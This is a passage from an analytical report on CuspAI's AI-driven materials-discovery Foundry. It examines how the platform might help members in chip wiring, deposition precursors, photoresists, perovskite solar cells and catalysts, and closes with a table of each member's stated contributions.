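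CuspAI does not appear to have announced a project with a named chip company since July. A\*STAR's agreement covers semiconductors but does not specify a material. John Doerr, one of CuspAI's investors, told Tech.eu at the launch that the company's platform was already helping to design "next-generation chip materials", but did not identify them.

### Wires that conduct worse as they shrink

CuspAI itself has the more specific goal of reducing or eliminating chipmakers' use of rare metals such as ruthenium and iridium. Both are mainly by-products of platinum mining, so supply is a bigger worry than the cost per chip. CuspAI has not said which uses it is targeting. The wires inside chips are a good example of such a use, although no member has named them as a target.

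Chipmakers began replacing aluminium wires with copper in 1997, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Ruthenium Interconnects On Tap*. Applied Materials says its customers build the copper wires by etching a trench into an insulator and lining it with a barrier that keeps copper from migrating into the chip. They then add a liner that helps the copper stick, and fill the trench with copper.

In a large piece of copper, an electron travels about 40 nanometres on average before something deflects it. In a narrower wire it keeps hitting the walls and the boundaries between crystal grains. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* cites Samsung researchers who found that this raises resistance about tenfold in wires under 10 nanometres wide. A simple formula captures most of the effect:

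*ρ* = *ρ*₀(1 + 1.5*λ*/*w*)

Here *ρ*₀ is the metal's ordinary resistivity, *λ* is the average distance between deflections and *w* is the width of the metal. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and the real value depends on the roughness of the walls and the size of the grains. Copper's *ρ*₀ is 1.7 microohm-centimetres. Ruthenium's is 7.1, but its *λ* is only 6.6 nanometres.

Ruthenium may also need no liner, according to *Development of Growth Methods for Ru Metal*. The table below compares ruthenium and copper in square trenches. The copper has a 1-nanometre barrier on the sides and bottom, which is optimistically thin.

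| Width of trench | Copper (ohms per micrometre) | Ruthenium (ohms per micrometre) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 30 | 55 |
| 20 nm | 215 | 265 |
| 10 nm | 2,000 | 1,400 |

Ruthenium is worse than copper in the wide trench but better in the narrowest. In very narrow wires the second term of the formula dominates, so the best metal has the lowest *ρ*₀ × *λ*. This product is 68 for copper and 47 for ruthenium. MIRA could search for materials with a low product but, as with the band gap, it would need DFT rather than a potential such as UMA.

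Researchers have already compared most of the plausible candidates among the few dozen metallic elements, so a new material would have to be a compound. Its atoms would need to sit in a regular order, since misplaced atoms also deflect electrons. It would also have to stick to the insulator without spreading into it, and resist electromigration, in which a strong current gradually pushes atoms along the wire. The factory would have to be able to deposit it below about 400 °C and then etch or polish it.

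CuspAI wants to reduce the use of ruthenium just as some chip companies are finding new uses for it. LaPedus's *Scaling Copper Interconnects To 2nm And Beyond* reports that Applied Materials has extended the use of copper wiring with a liner of ruthenium and cobalt, and has tested the process on an AI chip of the 2-nanometre generation. Another option is molybdenum, which is far more abundant than ruthenium. A Lam Research executive told SemiWiki that chipmakers are moving to it from tungsten, another wiring metal. A new compound from CuspAI would therefore have to beat molybdenum as well as copper and ruthenium.

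Chipmakers also do this kind of modelling themselves. *Advances in Modeling of Interconnect Materials* (Magyari-Köpe and Wu, 2024) describes atomic-scale simulation at TSMC as an emerging tool for comparing wiring materials. MIRA would have to add to that work, for example by suggesting compounds the chipmakers had not considered.

### Molecules that deliver a film layer by layer

A chipmaker can use a new metal only if it can get the metal into the trench. Very thin films are usually made by atomic layer deposition, the method that ATLANT 3D adapts. The first gas in each round is the precursor, a molecule that carries the desired element, often as a metal atom with organic groups attached. Once the molecules cover the surface, no more can stick, so the coating is even all the way to the bottom of a deep hole. ASM's *The atomic path to artificial general intelligence* reports that the method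 now covers more than 80% of the periodic table. ASM makes deposition equipment but is not a founding member.

A precursor has to combine several properties that tend to conflict:

- It evaporates easily but doesn't fall apart in the hot pipes that carry it to the wafer.
- It sticks to the surface but not to other precursor molecules.
- It gives up its organic groups when the second gas arrives, so that little carbon stays in the film.
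- Its by-products leave as gases and do not damage the layers underneath.

Temperature makes the conflict worse. A hotter surface usually gives a purer film with larger grains, which conducts better. But the precursor also decomposes faster, which makes the film grow unevenly. If breaking the molecule's weakest bond takes 150 kilojoules per mole, raising the temperature from 250 °C to 310 °C makes decomposition about 35 times faster.

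Researchers at UNIST, a South Korean university, developed a ruthenium precursor that stays intact up to 400 °C. In the group's calculations (Nakatsubo, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025), the molecule attaches preferentially to ruthenium and its oxide, while growth on silicon dioxide can start later. This could let chipmakers fill a hole upwards from metal at the bottom, which helps avoid gaps.

CuspAI's tools seem well suited to this problem. The CSD contains many metal-organic molecules, and Meta trained UMA on both molecules and surfaces. However, a precursor reacting with a wafer involves a molecule and a surface together, and UMA's user has to choose the DFT method of either the molecule dataset or the surface dataset.

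How an insulating film is made matters as much as the molecule it is made from. Researchers at Merck's electronics business (EMD in the United States) made more than 1,100 insulating films from 17 precursors, or about 65 per precursor, according to EMD Group's *IEEE International Interconnect Technology Conference (IITC) 2024* (2024). They wanted the strongest film for each dielectric constant, which measures how much charge neighbouring wires store between them. A lower constant allows faster signals. Pores lower the constant, but they also nearly eliminate heat conduction, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Thermal Trap*, so they would make heat even harder to remove from stacked chips.

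CuspAI lacks data like Merck's collection, in which one company measured mediocre films as well as good ones. Films like these are usually glassy, so a model that generates crystals could not describe them, but CuspAI could use the data to choose better precursors. Merck has not said whether it will share any data with the Foundry.

### Photoresists and the shortage of photons

Before etching a trench, the factory marks where it goes. A machine called a scanner projects a pattern of light onto a photoresist, a coating that becomes easier or harder to dissolve where the light hits it. A liquid or gas then removes the unwanted parts of the coating.

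The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from the previous generation of scanners, so the same energy arrives in far fewer photons. At a typical dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 photons hit each square nanometre. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, a patch 5 nanometres square absorbs about 100. That number varies randomly by roughly its square root, so one patch might absorb 90 photons and the next 110. These differences give the finished wires rough edges.

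Doubling the dose would reduce the variation from 10% to 7%, but the exposure would take twice as long. A resist that absorbed twice as much light would achieve the same improvement at the original speed. Resists that contain metals such as tin absorb more light. A new resist would also have to withstand etching, release little gas in the scanner's vacuum and leave no metal behind. Many existing resists contain PFAS, so chipmakers have another reason to look for replacements.

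JSR and Fujifilm both sell photoresists. Lam Research has developed one called Aether, which goes on as a dry film rather than a liquid. Lam's *Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* presents Aether as a key part of making 2-nanometre chips. None of the three companies has said it will work on photoresists through the Foundry.

### From a promising film to a working factory

CuspAI has already found that a long search can end without a useful material. Its early work with Meta on carbon capture started from a library of 300 trillion possible MOFs and narrowed them to ten, The Star reports. CuspAI managed to make fewer than ten of them, and Edwards said none outperformed materials already on the market. (The Kemira figure was the same, so it probably does count CuspAI's general library.)

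A chip material that works in the laboratory still has to pass many more tests, and purity is one of the hardest. A common limit for stray metal on a wafer is 10 billion atoms per square centimetre, which for copper is less than a billionth of a gram over a whole 300-millimetre wafer. The supplier has to meet such limits in every batch. A metal that is new to the factory can also spread to other products through shared machines, so managers may insist on separate equipment until they know the metal is safe. For the same reason, a factory would be reluctant to accept a sample from an ordinary university laboratory. Imec is especially useful to the Foundry because it has a research line for full-size wafers.

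The film also has to survive the rest of the production process, which can take hundreds of steps and about three months. Later steps expose it to heat, reactive gases, acids and polishing. If a cleaning fluid dissolves the new metal, engineers have to replace the fluid and check that the new one does not harm any other layer. Even a film with excellent properties can require too many changes to the rest of the process.

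Customers expect many chips to last for ten years, so engineers test them by speeding up ageing with heat. In the standard model, the speed-up depends on an activation energy, roughly the energy an atom needs to move. At 0.9 electronvolts, a wire ages about 12,000 times faster at 300 °C than at 105 °C, so a test of just over seven hours simulates ten years of use. If a new metal's activation energy is 0.6 electronvolts instead, the same test simulates only about five months. Engineers therefore have to measure a new metal's activation energy at several temperatures before they can trust the result, whereas for copper they have decades of experience to rely on.

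Chips also have so many connections that even very rare failures matter. If each chip has 10 billion connections and one in a billion fails, the average chip has ten faults and almost no chips work (assuming no spare connections). If one in 100 billion fails, about 90% of chips work. A laboratory that tests a few hundred connections cannot tell these two failure rates apart.

These stages explain why chip companies usually adopt new materials through long joint development, as Sacra's *Investor ties unlock semiconductor pilots* points out. They also limit how much time MIRA can save. If finding a material takes three years and getting it into production takes another seven, using MIRA to cut the search to six months would reduce the total from ten years to seven and a half. Halving the time to production instead would reduce the total to six and a half years, and doing both would reduce it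 to four.

David Fairen-Jimenez, a professor of molecular engineering at Cambridge who does not work with CuspAI, told Bloomberg that machine learning is "super useful" for developing materials, but that he expects no "magic coming from machine learning alone". Most of the work that remains in qualifying chip materials is physical testing, which supports his view.

### What rivals gain and risk

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell machines to many of the same chipmakers. Each could use MIRA to find a precursor for its next machine, or to learn sooner which materials its customers will want. Joining also protects them against being left out. Tokyo Electron believes the Foundry "could disrupt the current business model in the industry", though it has not explained how. Now, a chemical company often develops a precursor, an equipment maker builds a process around it and a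 chipmaker buys both. If Samsung could get the precursor and the process from MIRA, it might depend less on its suppliers.

The main risk is that a company's request reveals its plans to a rival. If Lam asked for a chlorine-free molybdenum precursor that works at 350 °C, anyone at Applied Materials who heard about it would have a good idea of what Lam was developing. Private instances keep the companies' files apart, but the same CuspAI scientists might work on projects for both. If MIRA gave two rivals similar molecules, the first to file a patent might also be able to stop the other from using its own.

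Geetika Gupta, a senior director at Nvidia, expects her company to work mostly in "three-way collaborations" with CuspAI and one other partner. She told Bloomberg that companies treat much of the relevant information as "secret sauce". On its *Technology* page, VisionPower (VSMC) similarly warns of legal action over unauthorised disclosure of its processes. The chip part of the Foundry may therefore consist of separate projects that use the same software.

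Chip companies work with rivals when the task is narrow enough. In 2025, Resonac listed 27 companies in JOINT3, a group that develops materials and equipment for interposers, the layers that connect several chips in one package. Its members include Applied Materials, ASMPT and Hitachi High-Tech. The same year, Lam Research and JSR agreed to cross-license technology and collaborate. Lam is also expanding its joint research with imec, including work on dry resist, according to Lam's *Lam and imec Expand Collaboration to Advance Manufacturability of Next-Gen 3D Integration*. All of these arrangements have a more clearly defined subject than the Foundry.

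The equipment makers have other places to develop materials. Applied Materials plans to invest $5 billion in its EPIC research centre in Silicon Valley, about 11 times the size of CuspAI's latest funding round. Samsung will work there on new materials for chips several generations ahead, according to I-Connect007's *Applied Materials Adds Samsung Electronics to $5B EPIC R&D Center*. Reuters' *Applied Materials forges partnerships with Micron and SK Hynix* (2026) reports that these two competitors of Samsung have also joined. Applied Materials claims that the centre could cut the time from early research to full production by up to half, according to TimesTech's *Applied Materials Partners with SCREEN Holdings for Advanced Wafer Cleaning*. If so, EPIC would shorten the stages where MIRA helps least, and Applied Materials could benefit from using both.

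The Foundry's most promising chip projects would probably involve companies at different stages of the supply chain. For example, MIRA could propose a precursor, Merck could make it, Lam could develop the deposition process and Samsung could test the film on its wafers. These companies would have less reason to keep secrets from one another than three equipment makers, and each would have something to sell or use if the film worked. They would still have to agree on who owned the molecule and whether Merck could sell it to Samsung's competitors.

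## Hyundai, Henkel and the energy and chemical companies

Hyundai Motor Group was working with CuspAI long before the Foundry launched. In September 2025, it invested in CuspAI and announced a partnership on "sustainable energy applications", Kahn reported. Kahn suggested this could mean batteries or hydrogen fuel cells, but neither company appears to have confirmed it.

Two months later the companies signed an agreement in Cambridge. It sets up a framework for work "across multiple domains", according to Hyundai Motor Group (2025), which wants materials with better efficiency, durability and stability. Those aims are broad enough to apply to a battery, a fuel cell or a plastic bumper. CuspAI wrote in its review of 2025 that it had started work on materials for future vehicles. Hyundai said at the Foundry's launch that the two had been tackling "fundamental materials science challenges",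 but neither company named a material in these statements.

The companies do not appear to have announced any results either. The partnership is now 15 months old, and Edwards says CuspAI can find a new material in six months. Hyundai may have candidate materials that it is keeping secret from other carmakers, or the work may be going slowly.

If Hyundai does want battery materials, CuspAI's tools could help with part of the problem. A solid electrolyte, for example, must let lithium ions through quickly, block electrons and not react with the electrodes. Molecular dynamics in kUPS can estimate how fast the ions move. Calculating whether the electrolyte will crack after 1,000 charges is much harder.

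### Henkel

Henkel does not appear to have commented publicly on the Foundry or named a project. The German company sells adhesives, sealants, coatings, detergents and hair products. Its adhesives business has customers in more than 800 industry segments, according to Henkel's *Open innovation and venturing*, so its membership alone gives little idea of what it wants from the Foundry.

Henkel's existing battery products suggest one possible application. The company offers structural adhesives that hold up to 12 megapascals, about 120 kilograms per square centimetre, but can be released for repairs (Henkel, 2025). Inverse design is meant for conflicting requirements like these, where a glue must survive a crash but also release on demand. But cured glue is a tangle of molecules, so a model trained on crystals would probably be more useful for choosing the ingredients.

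### Oxford PV, Caelux and solar cells

Oxford PV and Caelux add a thin layer of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal, to silicon solar cells. Oxford PV was the first company to ship commercial panels of this kind and has a factory in Germany, according to AltEnergyMag's *Oxford PV Recognised in 2026 Global Cleantech 100 for Breakthrough Solar Innovation* (2026). The American company Caelux puts the perovskite on glass, which other manufacturers combine with their own silicon cells. It completed its first order in July 2025, according to PV Tech's *Caelux ships first order of perovskite glass technology* (2025).

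Oxford PV has promised to share its expertise in solar materials with the Foundry. Caelux has said more about what it hopes to gain. Its chief executive, Scott Graybeal, says in PV Tech's *Oxford PV, Caelux join global AI venture to advance materials discovery* that access to "the world's leading data set" will speed up the company's work. Neither company has announced a project with CuspAI. Caelux has since signed agreements with two Indian manufacturers covering 7 gigawatts of panels. These almost certainly rely on materials it already had, because they came so soon after the Foundry's launch.

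The second layer helps because silicon wastes much of the energy in blue light. Silicon's band gap is 1.1 electronvolts (eV), and any photon energy above that turns into heat. A blue photon carries about 2.8 eV, so silicon wastes at least 1.7 eV. A perovskite with a band gap of 1.7 eV wastes only 1.1 eV and lets infrared light through to the silicon below. Typical silicon cells convert 20–22% of sunlight into electricity, and the combination can exceed 30%, according to the University of Oxford's *Revolutionising solar power technology*.

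### Why an efficient perovskite may not last

Buyers expect solar panels to work for 25 years or more. Suppose a perovskite-silicon panel starts at 27% efficiency and loses 3% of its output each year, while a silicon panel starts at 22% and loses 0.5%. After about eight years, the silicon panel produces more electricity per year, and over 25 years it produces 8% more in total.

The perovskites in solar cells have the formula ABX₃. B is usually lead, X is iodine or bromine, and A is a larger ion that fits into the gaps between them. Formamidinium lead iodide, a common choice, has a band gap of about 1.5 electronvolts. Replacing around a quarter of the iodine with bromine raises it to 1.7 electronvolts, which suits pairing with silicon. But in sunlight the iodine and bromine can separate into iodine-rich and bromine-rich patches. Charges collect in the iodine-rich patches, where the band gap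 is lower, and the cell loses voltage. The risk generally grows with the amount of bromine.

The A ion causes another conflict. Chemists estimate whether it fits with a tolerance factor based on the radii of the three ions:

*t* = (*r*A + *r*X) / (√2 × (*r*B + *r*X))

A perfect fit gives 1, and most perovskites fall between about 0.8 and 1. For lead iodide, the main options are:

| A ion | Tolerance factor | Main problem |
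|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.85 | Crystal turns into a yellow form that absorbs little light |
| Methylammonium | 0.91 | Ion breaks down and escapes as gas when hot |
| Formamidinium | 0.99 | Crystal turns into a yellow form, as with caesium |
| 20% caesium, 80% formamidinium | 0.96 | The two ions must stay mixed |

Methylammonium fits well but is the least durable of the three. Manufacturers can avoid it by mixing the other two, but this complicates the recipe. The mixing is a form of disorder, so MIRA might miss the most practical materials if its generative models cannot represent disorder.

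### What simulation can predict about a perovskite

Simulation can estimate the band gap fairly well, but its accuracy depends on the method. The PBE form of DFT normally gives band gaps that are too small. Lead is so heavy that relativity also affects its electrons, and leaving this out makes the gap too large. In lead iodide perovskites the two errors are each about 1 electronvolt and nearly cancel, so a PBE calculation without relativity gives almost the right answer. If a company replaces the lead with tin to avoid lead's toxicity, the errors no longer cancel. MIRA would need a more demanding method to compare the lead and tin materials fairly.

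Lifetime is much harder to predict. One cause of ageing is that iodide ions move through the crystal by jumping into empty sites. In 2015, before he joined CuspAI, Aron Walsh and colleagues calculated that the energy barrier to such a jump in a common perovskite is about 0.6 electronvolts. With that barrier, an ion jumps roughly 3,000 times a second at 45 °C. UMA simulates 1.4 nanoseconds a day, so a simulation would take about 600 years to show one jump.

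Researchers get around this by calculating the barrier directly, but an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the predicted speed by a factor of 38. If these jumps alone determined the panel's lifetime, that error could turn a prediction of 25 years into one of eight months. Ions also move more easily along the boundaries between crystal grains, which a calculation on a perfect crystal leaves out.

Potentials such as UMA are trained on data for atoms whose electrons are in their lowest-energy state, so they cannot directly simulate sunlight separating iodine from bromine. The crystal's structure also does not indicate whether the seal around the panel will keep out water for decades.

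Outdoor conditions therefore still have to be tested. Eight hours a day at 45 °C for 25 years adds up to 73,000 hours. With a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts, heating the cell to 85 °C speeds up the jumps by a factor of about 11.5, so simulating those hours takes nearly nine months. The test may still miss damage from daily warming and cooling, or from the ions mixing again each night.

CuspAI could probably help Oxford PV and Caelux most by ranking recipes before these tests. It could also search for molecules that coat the perovskite and block its surface defects. The crystal databases contain many suitable molecules, and a coating would not require a new perovskite. Neither company has said it plans to do this.

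### Topsoe, Johnson Matthey and Umicore

Topsoe, a Danish catalyst maker, has the most specific project in this group. In November 2025 it agreed with CuspAI and the Technical University of Denmark to look for catalysts for making aviation fuel with electricity, according to *New Collaboration Announced* (2025) from CAPeX, a research centre led from the university. To make such fuel, an electrolyser can use electricity to split water and carbon dioxide, and further catalysts then turn the resulting gases into liquid fuel.

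CuspAI wrote a month later that it had begun "deployments" with Topsoe. Topsoe's *The fifth paradigm* (2026), published six weeks before the launch, is more cautious. In it, research director Matthias Schwab says the company is exploring uses of AI in catalysts, electrolysis and batteries and is "looking into direct collaborations". He also says it is still unclear whether companies' secret data can be used in machine learning, and how to "reset these loops" when a project ends. A member leaving the Foundry would face the same problem.

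Johnson Matthey and Umicore make catalysts and refine precious metals. Neither appears to have announced a contribution to the Foundry or a project with CuspAI. Johnson Matthey has also joined the Accelerated Catalyst Design Foundry, a separate American project. *New catalysts can take 20 years to develop* (Cozier, 2026) says the project aims to bring new catalysts to market in five years or less. The project's members include Lila Sciences, one of CuspAI's competitors.

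### Replacing iridium

CuspAI wants to replace iridium and ruthenium in chips. The metals have "other high-tech applications", according to GMX's *Jeff Bezos and UK government invest in British startup CuspAI*. An important one is in PEM electrolysers, which make hydrogen by splitting water across a polymer membrane. Decarbonisation Technology's *August 2025 Issue* (2025) lists iridium and ruthenium oxides as the materials for the oxygen-producing electrode.

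Mines produce only about 7.5 tonnes of iridium a year. An electrolyser might need 400 kilograms per gigawatt, so a full year's supply would be enough for about 19 gigawatts of new capacity. A substitute has to conduct electricity and release oxygen quickly without dissolving in acid at high voltage. Most cheaper metals dissolve under these conditions. Ruthenium oxide works faster than iridium oxide but dissolves sooner, and ruthenium is also scarce.

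Density functional theory (DFT) can estimate how strongly oxygen-containing molecules bind to a surface, which helps to rank catalysts by speed. Interatomic potentials can now also simulate a catalyst's surface rearranging itself, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI meets electrocatalysis*, though reliable experimental data are scarce. Simulations still can't cover years of slow corrosion, so a laboratory would have to run the electrode and measure how much metal ends up in the water.

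The members have different interests in replacing iridium. Electrolyser makers would welcome a substitute, but the launch list does not include a company that specialises in electrolysers. Topsoe's high-temperature electrolysers do not need iridium. Johnson Matthey sells the metal, and its *New collaboration to develop high-impact PGM technologies* describes a programme with two mining companies to find new uses for platinum-group metals, which include iridium. The company might therefore prefer a catalyst that uses less iridium to one that uses none.

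### Universal Display and light-emitting molecules

Universal Display Corporation (UDC) develops materials for OLEDs, screens in which organic molecules produce light. It offers the Foundry chemistry expertise and hopes for new opportunities across "the broader field of organic electronics". It has not named a molecule or project.

A search for iridium substitutes could interest UDC. When electricity excites the molecules in an OLED, about three quarters of them enter a state from which ordinary organic molecules rarely emit light. Adding a heavy iridium atom lets molecules emit light from this state, so UDC's best-known materials contain iridium. Blue is the hardest colour because its excited states carry enough energy to damage the molecule. The Cambridge Structural Database contains many related molecules, but UMA does not model excited states, so CuspAI would need other quantum calculations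 to predict colour and lifetime.

### 3M, Mitsui Chemicals and Goodyear

3M says it will combine AI, data, manufacturing and expertise to discover and scale up materials faster. It does not name a target application, but replacements for PFAS would be plausible, since 3M promised in 2022 to stop making them by the end of 2025.

Mitsui Chemicals wants faster research and a higher success rate for new businesses. It also mentions "internalizing cutting-edge technologies", which suggests it wants to learn the methods and use them itself. Its statement does not describe a specific contribution.

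The launch release carried by North American Clean Energy lists Goodyear but doesn't describe its role. An obvious problem for a tyre company to bring would be the trade-off between grip and fuel efficiency. Rubber grips the road by turning some of the energy of its movement into heat, but doing this with every rotation wastes fuel. Designers want rubber that loses energy during the very fast vibrations of skidding but loses little during the slower flexing of normal driving.

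This would be a difficult project for CuspAI because rubber has no repeating crystal structure, and its behaviour depends on long, tangled chains and on how the factory mixes in fillers. A simulation of a few nanoseconds is also far shorter than one turn of a wheel. CuspAI mentions polymers as a possible use of MIRA, but it would probably need simpler models that treat groups of atoms as single particles.

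### LG CNS, SoftBank and Shimadzu

LG CNS, a Korean IT company, has a clearer role than most of the manufacturers. It will be CuspAI's delivery partner in Korea, according to *LG CNS joins global AI alliance for new materials discovery* (Nam, 2026). It will manage customers' data and run the platform for them, so they do not need their own AI specialists or expensive equipment. It is targeting chip, chemical and energy companies and mentions heat resistance and carbon capture as examples, but has not named a customer.

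LG CNS has also published terms that CuspAI has not, covering two of the main questions about membership. It says that its customers' data will stay on dedicated servers and will not train AI models, and that customers will own the new materials. The promise about training seems to conflict with CuspAI's plan to learn from every Foundry project. Korean customers may be exempt, or LG CNS may mean only that their data will not train models shared with others. Customers would want the contract to specify which.

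SoftBank Corp., the Japanese telecoms company, says better materials are essential for energy, sustainability, computing and life sciences. It has not said what it will provide. It could use new materials itself, for example in light batteries for the high-altitude aircraft it is developing to carry mobile signals. The launch release only names Shimadzu, which makes scientific instruments, without describing its role. Shimadzu could plausibly help laboratories automate their measurements and send the results to MIRA in a standard format.

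The table shows what these members have stated publicly. "None known" means no public announcement is apparent. The entries for Goodyear and Shimadzu describe only the launch material.

| Member | Stated contribution | Stated target | Project with CuspAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Motor Group | None specific | Sustainable energy; efficient, durable and stable materials | Yes, but no material named |
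| Henkel | None known | None known | None known |
| Oxford PV | Expertise in solar materials | High-performance solar cells | None known |
| Caelux | None specific | Better perovskites and cheaper power | None known |
| Topsoe | Industrial expertise | Catalysts for aviation fuel | Yes, announced November 2025 |
| Johnson Matthey | None known | None known | None known |
| Umicore | None known | None known | None known |
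| Universal Display | Chemistry and OLED expertise | Organic electronics | None known |
| 3M | AI, data, manufacturing and expertise | Faster discovery and scaling | None known |
| Mitsui Chemicals | None specific | Faster research and new businesses | None known |
| Goodyear | Listed by name only | None given | None given |
| SoftBank Corp. | None specific | Energy, sustainability, computing and life sciences | None known |
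| LG CNS | Data management and platform operation in Korea | Heat resistance and carbon capture, as examples | Delivery partnership; no customer named |
| Shimadzu | Listed by name only | None given | None given |
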